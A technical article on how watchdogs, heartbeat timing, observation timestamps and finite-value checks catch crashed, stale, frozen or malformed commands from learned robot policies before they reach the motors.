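# Watchdogs and plausibility checks on commands from learned robot policies

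## What stands between a learned policy and the robot's motors?

A learned policy is a trained model that turns sensor data, and often an instruction, into motion commands for a robot. Many current policies are vision-language-action models, which combine vision, language understanding and action generation in a single neural network (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026, *Vision-Language-Action Safety*). Such a model usually needs a graphics processor, so it runs on an ordinary computer (the policy computer) that is not certified as a safety device. The policy computer sends the robot a stream of setpoints, each of which is a commanded target such as a joint position, a velocity, a torque or a tool pose.

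Engineers test this stream of commands with watchdogs and plausibility checks. A watchdog is a timer that triggers a reaction, usually a stop, unless a fresh signal resets it in time. A plausibility check tests whether a value could be valid, given fixed limits, earlier values or another measurement. Both come from conventional machine control, where the usual worry is a broken cable or a crashed program. A learned policy can also command the wrong motion while running exactly as designed. How much a check helps in that case depends on where it sits between camera and motor, and on which signals it receives there.

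### From camera image to motor current

*UniLAP* (2026), which presents a policy of the same name, describes one such path in unusual detail. The robot is an xArm7, a seven-joint arm with a two-jaw gripper, and a single camera on a tripod covers the scene. A client program on the robot's side queries the policy computer. The policy receives the current image, at 224 × 224 pixels, along with the seven joint angles and the gripper opening. About 188 milliseconds after the query, the client receives an action chunk, a short sequence of future setpoints from one inference. The chunk has 16 steps, each with seven joint offsets and a gripper command.

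Those steps are too far apart to send directly to the arm. The client plays them at 4.8 steps per second and interpolates about 42 joint targets per step, so that the arm's own controller gets a new target every 5 milliseconds. The client requests another chunk only after the sixteenth step. A full cycle takes about 3.5 seconds, during which the controller receives some 670 joint targets, all derived from one picture.

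Timings vary between laboratories, but the arrangement is much the same. In *Differentiate-and-Inject* (2026), the policy produces 25 actions per second for a UR3 arm, and the software splits each action into five sub-steps to match the arm's 125 Hz interface. In their survey of robot learning, *Neuro Inspired Robotics*, Zhang and Deng (2026) put a typical inference at 50 to 300 milliseconds and a typical chunk at half a second to two seconds.

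Next comes the motion controller, the robot's ordinary real-time controller, which turns setpoints into motor commands. Zhang and Deng describe it as a cascade of feedback loops, each faster than the one above. A joint loop running at up to 1,000 cycles per second compares the target with the measured position and works out a torque. A torque loop converts that into a motor current, and the drive electronics regulate the current at a higher rate still. For a Franka FR3, an arm common in research, *Tune to Learn* (2026) gives the joint loop as

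$$\tau = K_p(q_{des} - q) - K_d\,\dot{q} + \tau_{ff}$$

where $q_{des}$ is the commanded joint position, $q$ and $\dot{q}$ are the measured position and velocity, $K_p$ and $K_d$ set the stiffness and damping, and $\tau_{ff}$ is an added feed-forward torque. The policy supplies only $q_{des}$, 50 times a second. The loop itself runs 1,000 times a second, and no term in it stands for a person or an object in the way. If a hand blocks the arm, the difference between target and position grows, and the torque grows with it. As Zhang and Deng point out, a position servo cannot distinguish intended contact from an obstacle, and it pushes harder until something yields or a limit trips.

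The policy itself can be slow to correct this. In *FASTER*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) worked out the reaction time of a robot that finishes each chunk before requesting the next. Because an event can fall anywhere in the cycle, the reaction time is spread evenly between $L$ and $2L + E$, where $L$ is the inference latency and $E$ is the time to execute the chunk. With the figures from *UniLAP*, the range is 0.19 to 3.7 seconds, with a mean just under 2 seconds. Requesting the next chunk while the current one is still running shortens the mean by only half the inference latency. A worker who moves a hand into the arm's path at the wrong moment therefore has to depend on something between the policy and the motors for protection.

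### Ordinary software and safety-rated parts

Developers put checks further down, mostly in ordinary software. In *Prism-GRPO* (2026), the program that drives a six-joint Piper arm limits the change in each joint target to 0.05 radians (about 3 degrees) per control tick. If any requested change exceeds the limit, the program scales all six by the same factor, which preserves the direction of the motion. The gripper is exempt. *Human Preference Modeling Using Visual Motion Prediction Improves Robot Skill Learning* (2026) runs the policy on one PC at about 10 Hz and the motion controller on another at about 1,000 Hz. It clips every commanded rotation to 0.25 radians because large rotations can cause errors in the controller. *Tune to Learn* limits torque and caps its rate of change at 990 newton-metres per second.

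These checks are simple to add and prevent damage. But each is a few lines in a program with no safety rating, and a crash, a bad configuration file or a careless update can disable one without anybody noticing. Manufacturers also separate safety-rated functions from the rest. Franka Robotics' *Hardware Manual Franka Research 3 Arm*, for example, tells the integrator not to rely on functions without a safety rating being available. The distinction matters especially for the Franka Control Interface (FCI), which is a natural place to connect a learned policy. Franka Robotics' *Overview* explains that an external PC can use the interface to send torque, position or velocity commands at 1,000 Hz. The company's *FR3 certification remarks* list the arm's safety functionalities as applying only "with limitations for FCI Usage".

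A check inside the model is not safety-rated either. Google DeepMind designed its Gemini Robotics models to stop work when a person enters the robot's operating area, but its *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* states that this "is not a guaranteed safety-rated system".

The safety controller is a separately engineered, safety-rated part of the robot that can force a stop. One layout in Texas Instruments' *Designing functional safety architectures for industrial robots* (2022) places two separate microcontrollers beside the robot's central processors. Each microcontroller implements one of two safety channels, so that no single fault disables the protection. Lundteigen (2026) explains in *Machine Safety* that ISO 13849, a general standard for the safety-related parts of machine controls, requires a builder who combines safety and non-safety functions in one control system to show that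 the non-safety functions cannot block or delay the safety functions, even when something has failed.

The safety controller mainly monitors the robot's own motion, along with signals from emergency-stop buttons and protective devices such as light curtains. Universal Robots' *Safety Functions Table*, for instance, lists limits on joint position, speed, force and momentum, among others, but no check on whether a setpoint suits the task. In many robots, the safety controller never reads the policy's setpoints. Because it monitors motion, it will stop an arm that moves too fast whether the cause is a bug, a bad chunk or a failed encoder. But it will not stop an arm that moves slowly towards the wrong place while staying within all its limits.

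### Safety functions, ratings and stops

A safety function is a specified protective behaviour with a rated reliability, and it includes the sensor, logic and actuator. In *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026) cite an example from their employer, Siemens, in which a fail-safe controller evaluates the signal from an emergency-stop button, and two contactors (heavy electrical switches) cut power to the actuators.

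The usual measure of a safety function's reliability is PFH, its average frequency of dangerous failures per hour. Universal Robots gives a PFH below 1.8 × 10⁻⁷ for each safety function of its arms. At a constant rate, that is less than one dangerous failure in about 630 years of continuous running. Any external device in the chain adds its own PFH to the total.

Two standard scales sort these figures into grades. The performance level (PL) runs from a, the least reliable, to e. The safety integrity level (SIL) uses numbers. Lundteigen sets them side by side:

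| Dangerous failures per hour (PFH) | PL | SIL |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | a | none |
| 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | b | 1 |
| 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | c | 1 |
| 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | d | 2 |
| 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | e | 3 |

The Universal Robots figure falls in the row for PL d, which is the level the company states. A rating also depends on the system's architecture and diagnostics, not just its PFH. According to *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (2026), the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-1, the safety standard for industrial robots, sets a lower requirement for Class I robots (PL b or SIL 1) than for those in Class II (PL d and SIL 2).

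A speed limit at PL d is very dependable, but the grade doesn't indicate whether speed was the danger. A check also doesn't earn a grade by working well in trials. Ding and colleagues gave their humanoid robot an obstacle stop based on lidar (laser ranging), but left it out of their safety argument because nobody had established its PL, its independence or its diagnostic coverage (the share of the dangerous failure rate that diagnostics detect).

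When a safety function triggers, it brings the machine to a safe state, in which the machine should not cause harm. For most machines that is a standstill, which can be reached in three standard ways. A category 0 stop removes power at once; a Universal Robots arm does this when a joint exceeds its internal torque limit. A category 1 stop brakes under control and then removes power, as the same arm does when somebody presses the emergency stop. A category 2 stop also brakes under control but leaves the power on. The arm uses it when a protective device such as a light curtain trips, so that work can resume easily.

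Cutting a robot's power can be dangerous. A walking humanoid falls over without power, so Ding and colleagues treat balanced standing as their robot's safe state. Even a fixed arm may drop what it holds when it loses power. Franka Robotics warns of this and adds that its arm sinks a few centimetres before the locking bolts hold it.

### Five kinds of fault in one handover

In an invented example, a robot arm picks a steel bracket from a tray and hands it across a bench to a worker. The policy sends chunks of setpoints to move the bracket across, then a gripper command to release it once the worker has hold of it. *vla.cpp* (2026) describes a similar task, in which a UR10e arm picks up a cup, carries it to a basket and releases it. Across 80 trials, every failure happened at the release.

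The simplest fault is that setpoints stop arriving, for example because the policy program crashes with the bracket halfway across the bench. Even this can be hard to recognize, because a robot that works in chunks normally pauses between them. *vla.cpp* reports round trips of 111 to 3,653 milliseconds for a new chunk with the same arm and task, depending on the computing hardware and software. A three-second gap could therefore be normal on one setup but mean that the policy has crashed on another.

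When output is frozen or stale, setpoints keep arriving on schedule but no longer reflect the current situation. For example, the inference program may hang while the client keeps repeating the last target. Or a network buffer may deliver a chunk that the policy computed before the worker stepped to the left, so the arm holds out the bracket to an empty spot. Some staleness is normal because every chunk is at least as old as its inference time, so only excessive staleness is a fault.

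Malformed output cannot be used as a command. The value for the elbow joint may be "not a number", the usual result of an undefined calculation, or the message may hold six joint values where the controller expects seven. Unit errors also count as malformed output. If the policy computer sends 90, meaning degrees, to a controller that expects radians, the command is for more than 14 full turns of the joint.

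A sudden jump occurs when consecutive values are each acceptable alone but too far apart. Chunks make jumps more likely because, as Zhang and Deng note, nothing forces a new chunk to agree with the one still running. *Understanding Asynchronous Inference Methods for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes jitter and discontinuities when software simply switches to each new chunk as it arrives. In the handover, one chunk might move the arm toward the worker's left hand and the next toward the right, making it lurch sideways while holding a piece of steel.

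A policy can also run normally but send harmful setpoints that look just like those of a good handover in timing, format and smoothness. For example, it might open the gripper half a second before the worker has a grip, dropping the bracket on someone's foot. Or it might mistake a forearm for an open palm and slowly press the edge of the bracket into it. The joint limit in *Prism-GRPO* would allow both accidents, because it doesn't apply to the gripper and the approach to the forearm is slow enough to comply.

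Such errors can matter even if they are rare. Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026), in *What “Safe Robot” Means*, observe that a robot that acts as intended 99% of the time and makes 10,000 movements a day makes 100 mistakes a day. Most would presumably hurt nobody, but a watchdog won't react to a mistaken command that arrives on time and within limits.

The categories overlap. If the camera freezes while the joint readings stay live, the policy may keep producing fresh, smooth setpoints for a scene that no longer exists. The fault began as a frozen signal, but to a check that inspects only the setpoints, it looks like a confidently wrong policy. For any given check, the category depends on how the fault appears at the point where the check sits.

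Google DeepMind's model card *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026) describes a policy that outputs only numerical robot actions. Google DeepMind recommends surrounding the model with other layers, including low-level controllers and hardware-specific functional safety mechanisms. Whoever builds those layers has to determine which of the five faults each check catches and how reliable they can claim it is.

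## How does the robot notice that the policy has stopped sending commands?

If the policy program crashes while the arm is carrying the bracket across the bench, the program cannot report the crash, so the only sign at the robot is that messages stop arriving. A watchdog detects this and stops the robot.

The sending program sends a heartbeat at regular intervals to show that it is still running. The heartbeat can be a separate message or the setpoints themselves. At the receiving end, a timer counts down from a fixed timeout, say 100 milliseconds, and every heartbeat restarts it. If the timer reaches zero, the robot stops. With a heartbeat every 20 milliseconds, this watchdog trips 80 to 100 milliseconds after a crash.

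Mecademic's *ConnectionWatchdog* describes a simple watchdog for the company's robots. The application sends a command containing a timeout, which can be as short as 1 millisecond, and must send the command again before that time runs out. Otherwise the robot stops moving and reports a safety stop. Mecademic intends this to cover both network failures and frozen or deadlocked applications. A timeout of zero cancels the watchdog.

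The timer has to run on the robot's side and use the robot's own clock, because a freeze on the policy computer could also stop a timer running there. Analog Devices' *Improving Industrial Functional Safety Compliance with High Performance Supervisory Circuits* makes the same argument about single chips. Most microcontrollers contain a watchdog, but a fault in the chip can disable it, so designers add a separate one with its own time base. The robot's clock and the policy computer's clock don't need to agree on the time of day, because the robot measures only the time between commands.

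The failures a watchdog can detect depend on what resets its timer. If any incoming packet resets it, the watchdog tests the network connection and the program that sends the packets. Resetting it only when a newly computed action chunk arrives also tests whether the policy is still producing output.

### Simple, windowed and challenge-and-response watchdogs

A simple watchdog has only an upper limit on the time between heartbeats. It catches a program that is stuck in a loop, but not one that finishes too early because it skipped part of its work. A windowed watchdog also has a lower limit, so a heartbeat that arrives too early also trips it. If a policy normally takes about 190 milliseconds per inference, a reply after 5 milliseconds probably means that the program returned an error or an old chunk without running the model. A watchdog with a window from 150 to 300 milliseconds would reject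 that reply.

Designers can also check that the program's steps run in order. In the scheme Analog Devices describes, each routine writes its own marker into a list, and the program sends the heartbeat only if every marker is correct. A policy client could use markers for "image received", "inference finished" and "chunk complete".

A challenge-and-response watchdog requires the microcontroller to calculate each response. The MAX42500 chip, for example, holds an 8-bit key. The microcontroller reads the key, computes the next value in a fixed pseudo-random sequence and writes it back within the time window. The sequence runs through all 255 non-zero values before it repeats, so a program that keeps sending the same byte fails. A correct response shows that the microcontroller can still calculate, but a small routine could keep responding correctly while the inference program hangs.

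IEC 61508, the basic functional safety standard, rates a windowed watchdog higher than a simple one. A policy that produces wrong commands with high confidence would still pass both, as well as a challenge-response check, because it finishes its inferences on time.

### The watchdog on a Universal Robots arm

Universal Robots' Real-Time Data Exchange (RTDE) interface lets an external program write values over a network into registers on the robot's controller. A program on the robot reads the registers and moves the arm. Universal Robots' *rtde_set_watchdog(variable_name, min_frequency, action=’pause’)* describes the watchdog for this interface. The robot program specifies an input variable, a minimum update frequency in hertz, and an action, which can be "pause" (the default), "stop", or "ignore", which leaves the program running. In the manual's example, the minimum frequency is 10 Hz,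 so the program stops if an integer register goes more than 100 milliseconds without an update.

Without the watchdog, it can be hard for the robot program to detect that the policy has crashed. Universal Robots' *Real-Time Data Exchange (RTDE) Guide* explains that inputs keep their last received value. After a crash, the registers therefore still hold the last setpoint, with no indication of how old it is. If the setpoint is a joint position, the arm moves there and stays, but if it is a joint velocity, the arm keeps moving at that velocity until a limit or an obstacle stops it.

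The guide also describes clients as sending inputs when values change. A client that follows this literally may send nothing while the policy holds the arm still, and the watchdog then trips although nothing has failed. A counter that increases with every message avoids this. The counter should go in one of the integer registers from 24 to 47, which the guide sets aside for external RTDE clients. The manual's example uses register 0, which the guide now reserves for fieldbuses.

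All RTDE watchdogs disappear when the robot program stops, so the program has to set them again at every start. Universal Robots' similarly named *logic_program_set_watchdog(action='pause')* covers a background program on the robot itself and has no connection with RTDE updates. The message on the operator's screen can also be confusing. In *Beginner question*, a thread on the company's forum, a user running an RTDE example got a protective stop with the text "Fieldbus input disconnected". One suggestion was to check the RTDE watchdog.

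Many laboratories stream setpoints through a ROS driver rather than RTDE. ROS is a widely used collection of open-source robot software. According to ROS's *ReverseInterface*, each message in this driver carries six motion values, a control mode and a timeout that limits how long the robot waits for the next message. ROS's *Class ReverseInterface* gives defaults of 20 milliseconds for streamed setpoints and 200 milliseconds for messages that control a whole trajectory. In an October 2025 log from the forum thread *UR10 arm used by ros, but twicthing*, the robot timed out waiting for a command about six minutes after the servo program started, and the script exited.

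This arrangement lets the sender set how long the robot waits for the next command before timing out. The documentation is inconsistent about the upper limit for real-time commands. The interface's page gives 1 second, while ROS's *Class RobotReceiveTimeout* lists a constant of 200 milliseconds. The same class has a setting that removes the timeout. A developer might use it to avoid nuisance stops, but it also removes the watchdog, so the robot program waits indefinitely for the next message.

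### Franka's rule of 20 lost packets

The Franka Control Interface is meant to receive a command every millisecond. According to Franka Robotics' *Minimum system and network requirements*, the network round trip, the client's calculation, and the robot's processing must all fit into that millisecond. In a sample test in the company's *Troubleshooting*, the round trip alone takes 0.24 milliseconds on average and 0.50 at worst. If a command arrives late, the interface drops it.

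A single dropped packet doesn't stop the arm. If the client sends positions or velocities, the robot extrapolates from the previous waypoints, keeping the acceleration constant. If the client sends torques, the robot reuses the last ones it received, so the torques no longer respond to the measured position. After 20 consecutive lost packets, or roughly 20 milliseconds, the robot stops with a communication error.

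The rule counts only consecutive losses. If every 20th packet arrived and the rest were lost, the count would never reach the limit of 20, even though the robot would be extrapolating 95% of the time. The robot might still stop, because the command that finally arrives may be far from the extrapolated motion, and Franka's interface stops the robot when there is a large difference between cycles. The client can also read the recent share of successful commands from a field in the robot's state and react before the count reaches 20.

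### How far the arm moves before the trip

The timeout determines how far the arm can move after the last good command. For a joint moving at speed $\omega$ with constant acceleration $\alpha$, the angle covered in time $t$ is

$$\Delta\theta = \omega t + \tfrac{1}{2}\alpha t^2$$

Suppose a joint is turning at 2 rad/s and accelerating at 10 rad/s² when Franka's packets stop. In 20 milliseconds it turns 0.040 + 0.002 = 0.042 radians. At a reach of 0.8 metres, that moves the tool about 34 millimetres. Under the same assumptions, a 10 Hz watchdog allows the joint to turn 0.25 radians, which moves the tool 200 millimetres.

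A Universal Robots arm that retains its velocity setpoint moves at a constant speed instead, so the calculation is simpler. The table compares a tool moving at 1.6 m/s (2 rad/s at a radius of 0.8 metres) with one moving at 0.25 m/s.

| Timeout | Example | Travel at 1.6 m/s | Travel at 0.25 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 ms | ROS driver, streamed setpoints | 32 mm | 5 mm |
| 100 ms | RTDE watchdog at 10 Hz | 160 mm | 25 mm |
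| 200 ms | RTDE watchdog at 5 Hz | 320 mm | 50 mm |
| 1 s | RTDE watchdog at 1 Hz | 1,600 mm | 250 mm |

Braking from 2 rad/s at 10 rad/s² adds 0.2 radians, or 160 millimetres at the same reach. Shortening the timeout would therefore reduce the total travel a lot if the timeout is one second, but very little if it is 20 milliseconds.

### Heartbeats that outlive the policy

These figures apply only if the messages stop when the policy does. When a learned policy stops, the client usually keeps sending interpolated setpoints, so the robot's watchdog times the client rather than the policy.

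In the *UniLAP* setup, for instance, if the policy computer loses power just after delivering a chunk, the client keeps sending targets at the usual rate for about 3.3 seconds, so a 20-millisecond watchdog at the arm would not trip during that time. On the UR10e in *vla.cpp*, a chunk of 25 actions at 20 Hz would likewise keep commands going for 1.25 seconds.

This matters less if the client waits for each chunk to finish before it requests another. The policy would not have received a new image during the chunk, so its failure changes nothing until the chunk ends. The arm then stands still, as it does during any slow inference. But many clients request the next chunk early to avoid the pause. *VLALagBench* (2026) treats the two modes separately because delay makes the arm wait in the first mode and act on an old observation in the second. In *SmolVLA* (2025), the client can send a new observation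 when 70% of the current queue is left. With the chunk from *vla.cpp*, the arm could then keep moving for another 0.9 seconds after an unanswered request.

When the queue runs out, the robot's behavior depends on the client. *Pixel* (Tao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a wheeled humanoid whose queue and whole-body controller stay on the robot even when a remote server runs the policy. A command loop independent of inference keeps supplying targets, and when the queue is empty it repeats the last one. This is sensible for a short delay, but after a crash the loop can repeat the same target for hours, and a watchdog that times the loop will never trip. A worker could think the motionless arm is switched off. If the policy was only stuck and then recovers, the arm may start moving while the worker is reaching past it.

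A separate heartbeat thread creates the same problem more directly. In an example from Universal Robots' *Script command interface*, the main loop sends a keepalive signal every control cycle while another thread sends the commands. This is reasonable there because the commands, such as setting the tool voltage, come several seconds apart. If a developer reuses that structure for a policy, the command thread can deadlock while the main loop keeps sending keepalives.

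A live heartbeat also doesn't prove that any other message got through. *Runtime Safety Engineering for AI-Driven Autonomous Mobile Robots* (Negri, 2026) analyzes hazards for warehouse robots at Amazon Robotics. In one scenario, radio interference destroys an emergency-stop message but the watchdog doesn't trip, and without an acknowledgement the loss goes undetected. Negri proposes that the receiver acknowledge every safety command within 10 milliseconds and that the sender repeat the command up to three times if no acknowledgement comes.

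### Tying the heartbeat to finished inferences

A program can keep its heartbeat from continuing after the policy has stopped by sending each beat only when an inference has just succeeded. *LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics with an ISO-Compliant Perception-Compute-Control Architecture* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to a neural network that detects people near a robot. Two identical boards run the detector and exchange heartbeats over a serial line. On each board, the program takes the newest image, runs the network, and then checks that the supply voltage is stable and that the run stayed within its time limit. If both are true, it outputs the result and sends the heartbeat. Otherwise it outputs an emergency stop. In a test that interrupted the heartbeat, the system detected the loss after 52 milliseconds, against a threshold of 50.

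The heartbeat is necessary even with the time limit, because the program checks the limit after the network has run. If the network never returns, the program never reaches the check, but the missing heartbeat still reveals the failure.

The same idea works for a policy that drives an arm through RTDE. The client increases a counter each time a complete new chunk arrives, and the robot monitors the register that holds it. The counter needs its own package, separate from the interpolated setpoints, which the client sends only after a finished inference. Universal Robots notes that one watchdog per input package is enough, which implies that any arriving package resets the watchdog, even if the counter inside hasn't changed. If the counter shared a package with the setpoints, each new setpoint would therefore reset the watchdog even after the policy had stopped. The controller accepts up to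 255 package layouts, so a separate one for the counter takes up little of that limit.

The robot then has two watchdogs. One monitors the setpoints and trips within 20 to 100 milliseconds if the client or the network fails. The other monitors the inference counter, so its timeout has to allow for a whole cycle. For a client that waits between chunks, *vla.cpp* gives the length of the cycle as the round trip plus the time to play the chunk. With its UR10e, that is about 1.4 seconds on the fastest setup and 4.9 seconds on the slowest.

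A client can react sooner by timing each request from when it sends the observation. In *ChunkVLA-AM* (2026), where the robot gets its chunks from a remote server, the client rejects a response after a network timeout. It then discards the rest of the current chunk, so that the robot doesn't keep executing queued actions after the server has stopped responding, and either requests a new chunk or halts. But this timer runs in the client, so the robot still needs its own watchdog in case the client crashes.

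### Choosing a timeout from measured delays

If the timeout is too short, the robot stops when an inference is merely slow. Frequent false trips interrupt production and give operators a reason to lengthen the timeout or disable it. If the timeout is too long, the arm travels too far before it stops. The developer needs to know how long the slowest normal inferences take, which is hard to tell from an average.

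Huang and colleagues timed their detector over 10,000 cycles in three scenarios. In the simplest scenario, inference took 25.05 milliseconds on average with a standard deviation of 0.51, but the slowest inference took 39.11 milliseconds, nearly 28 standard deviations above the mean. A common rule of thumb, the mean plus three standard deviations, would have set the timeout at 26.6 milliseconds and stopped the machine even though that inference was healthy.

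Policy response times can have much longer tails. *Actions as Language* (2025) measured a model that writes out its reasoning before acting. Over 30 runs, the median time was 6.1 seconds and the maximum was 48.8. In about 10% of cases, the model produced badly formatted output and the program had to try again. A few other runs took more than 45 seconds, apparently because of a computing bottleneck. No single timeout suits a distribution like that. Limiting the retries and counting a failed retry as a fault would be better.

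At the other extreme, *Learning Native Continuation for Action Chunking Flow Policies* (2026) found that inference on fixed hardware took about 170 milliseconds and usually varied by no more than one control step, or 33 milliseconds. The client also waits after a fast inference so that every delay is the same. This consistent timing would suit a windowed watchdog well, provided the client measures the inference time before adding the wait.

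The delay has to be measured on the robot's actual computer and network. Jung, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond LLM Serving*, timed four policies at 117 to 396 milliseconds on a desktop graphics card and 304 to 2,603 milliseconds on a small onboard computer. Running the model accounts for only part of the delay. In *Toward Real-Time VLAs* (2026), inference averaged 61.6 milliseconds over 620 calls, and getting the camera image into the program took another 33 milliseconds. *World Action Models in Real Time* (2026) attributes the variation in delay during operation to network jitter, graphics-processor scheduling and the length of the command queue.

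Watchdog timeouts need particular care on wireless links. *Adaptive Reinforcement Learning for Unobservable Random Delays* (2025) recorded the round-trip times of 100,000 packets, sent every 8 milliseconds, on each of two university Wi-Fi networks. The median was one 8-millisecond step on both. The 99th percentile was 16 steps in a busy library and 5 in an office after hours, but the maximum was 49 steps, or 392 milliseconds, in both places. The paper uses the 99th percentile as its upper estimate and treats the maximum as an outlier. That is reasonable for tuning a controller, but a watchdog with that timeout would trip far too often. At 125 packets a second, 1% means more than one late packet every second. Late packets tend to come in bursts, so there would be fewer separate trips than late packets, but still far too many.

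It is better to choose the timeout by starting from a tolerable rate of false trips. Suppose the policy that hands over the bracket completes one inference per second, or 28,800 in an eight-hour shift. To keep false trips to one per shift, no more than 1 inference in 28,800 may exceed the timeout. If none of $n$ independent measurements exceeds the timeout, the true rate is below about $3/n$ with 95% confidence. The developer would therefore need about 86,400 inferences, or three full shifts, with none over the limit. If a test of only 620 inferences found none over the limit, the true rate could still be as high as about 139 false trips per shift.

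The timeout's upper limit depends on how far the arm may travel before the stop begins. If the arm moves at 0.25 m/s and may cover 100 millimetres between a request and the start of the stop, the timeout can't exceed 400 milliseconds. On the desktop card, all four policies that Jung and colleagues timed would meet that limit, but the slowest would have only 4 milliseconds to spare, so a small network delay could trip the watchdog. On the onboard computer, the slowest inference takes more than six times the limit.

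In that case, no timeout satisfies both requirements, and the developer has to change the robot's speed, the hardware or the policy. At 0.125 m/s, the limit rises to 800 milliseconds, about twice the time the slowest policy takes on the desktop card. The developer would still have to measure how often delays exceed the limit. The same policy would still be far too slow on the onboard computer.

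## How can it detect commands that arrive on time but are frozen, stale or invalid?

Frozen, stale and malformed output can all arrive on time, so a watchdog may never trip. To detect these faults, the receiving program has to check the values in the message. For stale data, it also needs the time when the camera took the picture.

### Counters and capture times

A sequence counter is the simplest freshness test. The sender adds one to a number in each message, and the receiver compares it with the previous number. A repeated number means a duplicate, a gap means lost messages, and a lower number means messages arrived out of order.

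A counter, like a heartbeat, shows only that the program incrementing it is still running. Even a count of finished inferences keeps rising if the policy keeps processing the same image.

To also detect stale camera images, the check needs the time each image was captured. The camera or its driver stamps each image at exposure, and the policy program copies that stamp into the chunk of commands it computes. The client or motion controller then subtracts the stamp from the current time to get the age of the observation. The stamp must record the exposure time because, if a program stamps each image when reading it from a buffer, a stuck driver can return the same image repeatedly and every copy will seem new.

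Unlike a watchdog, this test compares times from two devices, so their clocks must be synchronized. A client that collects the images itself can avoid the problem by numbering each observation and recording the capture time on its own clock. The policy returns the number with the chunk, and the client looks up the capture time.

The table shows how four signals behave in the bracket handover.

| Situation | Setpoints change? | Message count rises? | Inference count rises? | Capture time |
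|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy correctly waits for the worker | No | Yes | Yes | Recent |
| Policy has crashed, client repeats the last target | No | Yes | No | Increasingly old |
| Network delivers chunks late | Yes | Yes | Yes | Old |
| Camera has frozen | Usually | Yes | Yes | Increasingly old |

Only the image's capture time distinguishes the healthy case from all three faults. However, it shows only that the image is recent, and a policy can still mistake a forearm for an open palm in a recent image.

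### A frozen camera can produce changing setpoints

A check for setpoints that have stopped changing requires no cooperation from the policy computer, but it can stop the robot when nothing is wrong. While the arm holds out the bracket and waits, a healthy policy should send the same position repeatedly, which would trip the check. The check may also miss a frozen camera.

In *Blackout vs. Freeze*, Suh, Han and colleagues (2026) tested this with two vision-language-action models, Physical Intelligence's π0.5 and NVIDIA's GR00T. In LIBERO, a simulated benchmark of tabletop tasks, they froze either the wrist camera or the camera that views the whole scene and left the other inputs live. With the wrist camera frozen, the first 20 commands, or one second of motion, pointed almost exactly where they would have with a working camera (median cosine similarity 0.99 to 1.00, where 1 means the same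 direction). By steps 50 to 79, the median had fallen to between −0.10 and 0.07, so the commands were almost unrelated to the correct direction.

When the wrist camera froze at the start of an episode, π0.5 kept the arm moving, with commanded movements on average 86% as large as normal. It completed none of its 150 episodes, and in 42.7% of them it displaced other objects by more than 2 centimetres, compared with 2.0% normally. At least one joint exceeded its speed limit in 38% of the episodes, so a speed check would have triggered in those but not in the rest. On a real WidowX arm, π0.5 failed all ten trials with a frozen wrist camera and five of ten with a frozen scene camera.

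A test for unchanged values works better on the camera images. Sensor noise makes consecutive raw images from a real camera differ slightly even when nothing moves, so several identical images in a row suggest a freeze. The test is unreliable in most simulators, where a motionless scene can produce identical images.

Another option is to compare the images with the robot's own movement. If the wrist has turned 10 degrees and the wrist camera's picture hasn't changed, the picture is stale. In *ActFovea*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a monitor that does this. It uses joint readings and recent actions to predict where the gripper should appear in the image, then compares the prediction with the actual image. It also checks for missing motion and close matches with earlier images. They tested it with the policy π0 on 40 simulated LIBERO tasks. When they froze both camera views until the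 end of the episode, the monitor brought the robot to a safe stop in time in all 2,000 episodes. The arm executed an average of two small actions after detection, compared with 259 when they disabled the stop.

However, the comparison works only when the arm is moving. Yu and colleagues point out that a nearly static image can mean either a legitimate pause or stale feedback. If the camera freezes while the arm is already waiting with the bracket, the joint readings show no movement to compare with the image, and the robot has to rely on capture times or image noise.

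### How old may an observation be?

An age limit set without allowing for normal delays can stop a robot permanently. Yu and colleagues also tried a simpler rule that pauses the robot when images are too old or repeat, and resumes when fresh ones arrive. When they kept both cameras three frames behind, the robot stayed paused and completed no tasks. Without any protection, the policy still completed 76.2% of the tasks.

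With frozen images, the simple rule paused the robot on 96.55% of queries. The paper still counts every one of those episodes as an unprotected failure because the rule never ended the task. An indefinite pause leaves a worker beside an arm that could move again as soon as one fresh image arrives, though the classification seems harsh for a rule that kept the arm still most of the time.

The limit also has to account for the observation ageing while a chunk plays. In the *UniLAP* setup, the picture is about 0.19 seconds old when the chunk arrives and 3.5 seconds old when the last setpoint goes out. A worker's hand moving at 0.5 m/s would travel 94 millimetres in 0.19 seconds and 1.76 metres in 3.5 seconds. A check that runs only when the chunk arrives would miss most of this movement. If the handover can tolerate 200 millimetres of hand movement, no setpoint can be based on a picture more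 than 400 milliseconds old. At 4.8 steps per second, the client could then play only the first of the 16 steps before it needed a newer chunk.

The limit on image age has to come from the hazard, because success rates don't provide an obvious cut-off. *RAVEL* (2026) varied the age of the image in simulated tasks with moving objects, using the same 450 episodes each time. Success fell from 46.89% with a delay of two control steps to 31.11% with eight, so the policy got worse but still succeeded fairly often. Inspecting the setpoints can't provide the limit either. *LIBERO-VPro* (2026) describes actions based on outdated images as potentially "individually plausible but inappropriate for the present state".

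Some policies mix old and new inputs on purpose. The policy in *Leap-VLA* (2026) reuses the output of its slow vision-language part for several control steps and combines it with newer observations. It also receives the age of the reused output as an input. A single capture time can't describe such a command, so the client needs a separate capture time and age limit for each input. During training, the age of the reused output varied at random from zero to the normal refresh interval plus a margin for jitter. The top of that range is a natural limit, because the policy wasn't trained on anything older.

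### How NaN passes a limit check

Computers usually store joint angles and speeds as floating-point numbers, which can also hold special values such as infinity and NaN ("not a number"). Infinity comes from dividing a non-zero number by zero, or from a calculation whose result is too large to store. NaN comes from calculations such as zero divided by zero or infinity minus infinity. Arithmetic on NaN almost always gives NaN again, so one bad value inside a neural network can spread to every joint in the output.

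Every ordered comparison with NaN is false. NaN is not greater than 2, not less than 2, and not equal to anything, including itself. A limit check that looks for bad values therefore lets NaN through:

```
if x > upper or x < lower:
    reject(x)
else:
    send(x)          # NaN ends up here
```

The safe form looks for good values and rejects everything else:

```
if isfinite(x) and x >= lower and x <= upper:
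    send(x)
else:
    reject(x)        # NaN and infinity end up here
```

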